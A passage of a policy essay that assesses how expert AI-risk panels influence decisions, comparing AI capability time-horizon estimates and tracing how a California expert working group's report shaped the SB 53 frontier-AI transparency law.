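The two figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Bengio and colleagues don't name a measure alongside their claim, but "reliably" fits a success rate of 80% much better than one of 50%. METR's 50% horizon for its leading model was at least 16 hours in May, so comparing it with the half-hour would suggest that AI had improved more than thirtyfold. The 80% figure gives a sixfold rise.

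Even a sixfold rise is surprisingly large. The February report's evidence ends in early December. At the doubling time of four to seven months that the UN panel cites, half an hour then would have grown to about 50 to 70 minutes by early May. One unusually good model may have jumped ahead of the trend. "About half an hour" and "some tasks" are also imprecise, so the comparison is better evidence of a large rise in capabilities than of its exact size.

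Bengio and colleagues were probably right about late 2025, but a minister who relied on their sentence in May would have badly underestimated the best model. The UN panel had a shorter delay. Its co-chair, Maria Ressa, told journalists on 1 July that its figures ran through May, which already felt "like a while ago", according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. A panel can help readers by printing the measure, the date of the newest evidence and the recent rate of growth beside each capability finding. The growth rate would have corrected only part of the minister's error, so the panel should also point to a more frequently updated source.

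Forecasters may have underestimated progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the size of the number suggests that it refers to the 80% horizon. If so, the best model was within 20 minutes of the forecast by May, and the same doubling times would bring its horizon to between 6 and 11 hours by the end of the year. A single median reveals little about accuracy, because it gives a 50% chance of a higher result and so scores 0.25 whether the result is higher or lower. Over many questions, however, about half the results should be above the median. If nearly all of them are, the experts as a group underestimate progress.

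### Citation, argument and decision

A citation shows only that someone in government, or a member of their staff, knew about a report. Advice has more influence when it changes an argument, for instance when opponents of a law stop denying a danger and instead dispute the cost of preventing it.

Earlier drafts of a law can help show whether advice changed the decision itself. If a provision first appears after a panel's report and uses the panel's own unusual terms, it probably came from the report. Rejected advice is also informative, because a government that adopted only what it already wanted was probably using the panel to justify its existing plans. Politicians' statements are weaker evidence, since they may credit experts to make a political compromise look scientific.

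California has a good public record of one such case, with drafts, staff analyses and transcripts of hearings.

### From the veto to SB 53

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked three experts to study how California should govern frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had lobbied against the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

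The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. Bommasani and colleagues, who did most of the writing, summarised the criticisms and listed the changes they had made. They did not name the critics, so readers cannot match a change to the person who asked for it. The final report came out on 17 June.

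Bommasani and colleagues wrote that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, but they gave no probabilities of their own. Following the International AI Safety Report, they separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams and biased results, from those with unclear but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They argued that governments need not wait to observe a harm before acting, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. They also treated gaps in the evidence as a reason for rules that would make companies produce more evidence.

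Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, did not wait for the report before starting his next bill, SB 53. An early version declared an intent to pass safeguards that might include the working group's findings (LegiPlex, 2025). For much of the first half of 2025, the bill covered only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Wiener told a hearing on 16 July that he had since added the group's recommendations (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

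The table compares the group's advice with earlier bills and with the final law, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| The working group's advice | What SB 53 does | Earlier versions of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees responsible for serious safety risks | SB 1047 and the early SB 53 |
| Make companies disclose how they manage risk | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | SB 1047, which required safety protocols |
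| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and members of the public may report them | SB 1047, for developers |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators | SB 1047, which required audits |
| Keep thresholds flexible, and consider how early, how easily and how independently anyone can check them | A state department recommends updates every year, using the same three tests | SB 1047 had a board to update its scope, but the three tests appear to be new |

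The last row contains the best evidence of influence. Bommasani and colleagues listed three practical considerations for choosing a threshold, and the law lists the same three, in the same order, for the California Department of Technology, which must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. CalCompute did not come from the report, which treated public funding for computing as outside its scope.

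### What the legislature left out

The group's sixth principle named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. The law's opening findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations. The July version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. That month, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that nobody understood the technology better than its developers and that auditors would not make it safer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, lists the removal of the audit requirement among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

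Legislators also narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections by removing contractors. Bommasani and colleagues had strengthened their discussion of people who are not employees after reading comments on their draft.

The thresholds are a more mixed case. The group advised against relying on computing power alone, or on general measures of company size. SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power alone and reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. However, the group accepted that a law meant to protect start-ups might exempt small companies, and Wiener said protecting start-ups was one of his aims.

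Without audits, the state has few ways to check what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advisory group had called its approach "trust but verify", but the legislature adopted the verification part less fully.

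### How much credit the group deserves

Officials described the link between the report and the bill in different ways. Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group, although it acknowledged that the report endorsed no specific legislation. Wiener said more cautiously at a hearing on 11 September that he had incorporated "aspects" of the report, according to CalMatters' transcript (2025). The group's leaders were also careful, writing in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

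Both politicians had reasons to credit the experts. Newsom could show that his veto had led to something better, and Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had rejected his last bill. In July, Wiener told legislators that he had to make sure the administration was "on board". An obvious way for him to do that was to borrow from the governor's experts, whether or not they had changed his mind.

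Wiener would probably still have proposed a law without the group. MultiState found that the group's draft principles closely resembled SB 1047, so some ideas the second bill took from the report may have originally come from the first bill. The large developers had also voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, which made a law requiring them less controversial.

The group may have mattered more to the law's passage than to its contents. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and his experts, including one of that bill's opponents, had since provided an empirical basis for legislation. But SB 53 had also become much weaker by the time he signed it, after negotiations with companies and his own staff, and that could also explain why it passed. KQED's headline was *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Jacqui Irwin,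 an Assembly member who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 in July, but she spoke of balancing safety with innovation and of the governor's veto message, and cited none of the group's findings.

The group's report affected the text of a law within 15 weeks, even though it stressed how much evidence was missing. This candour may have helped, because it suited a governor who wanted to act without imposing strict rules. But it may also have given legislators a better excuse to drop audits, because the report described the evidence for the worst risks as unclear. Nobody wrote a more confident report for the same governor, so it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

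### The international reports

The International AI Safety Report influenced the same law indirectly. Bommasani and colleagues built on its January 2025 edition and quoted its account of the evidence dilemma. The Assembly committee's staff quoted the same passage. The law's findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks, in nearly the same words Bommasani and colleagues used to summarise the international report.

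This is good evidence that the report was cited and some evidence that it shaped the argument. It does not show that the report changed a decision, because SB 1047 had targeted similar dangers before that edition appeared. Some of the ideas may also have reached the California report through its contributors, since Bommasani helped write both reports and Bengio reviewed the California draft.

The UN panel was guaranteed a hearing at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so the presentation of its report there is not evidence of influence. The Dialogue cannot bind any government, so the most the panel could expect was to change what governments argued there. In practice, governments can easily ignore the report because none has to reply, although the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said before the meeting that the realities in it were "impossible to set aside", as quoted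 in UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*. Better evidence of influence would be a government that changed its position after Geneva and gave one of the panel's findings as its reason.

The report also came too late for one of the year's main decisions. The American government had restricted access to two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, and reversed itself before the panel published anything. At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist pointed out that the government had restored access the night before.

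The California group wrote for one governor, who had promised to act and would soon have a bill to sign. The UN panel writes for 193 governments, and its report was not tied to a decision any of them had to make. These circumstances probably explain more of the difference in documented use than the way either group worded its uncertainty.

### Questions for judging a panel

1. Do any of the panel's forecasts have a probability, a date and a measure that will settle them?
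2. Does the panel publish its old forecasts beside the outcomes, including the ones it got wrong?
3. Can a reader see which model each finding on capabilities concerns, and how old the newest evidence is?
4. When members disagreed, did the panel give the reasons on each side?
5. Which decision was the advice meant to inform, and did it arrive in time?
6. Which parts of the decision first appeared after the advice, and which were in earlier drafts?
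7. What did the government leave out, and who had asked it to?
8. Who claims that the advice mattered, and what do they gain if others believe it?
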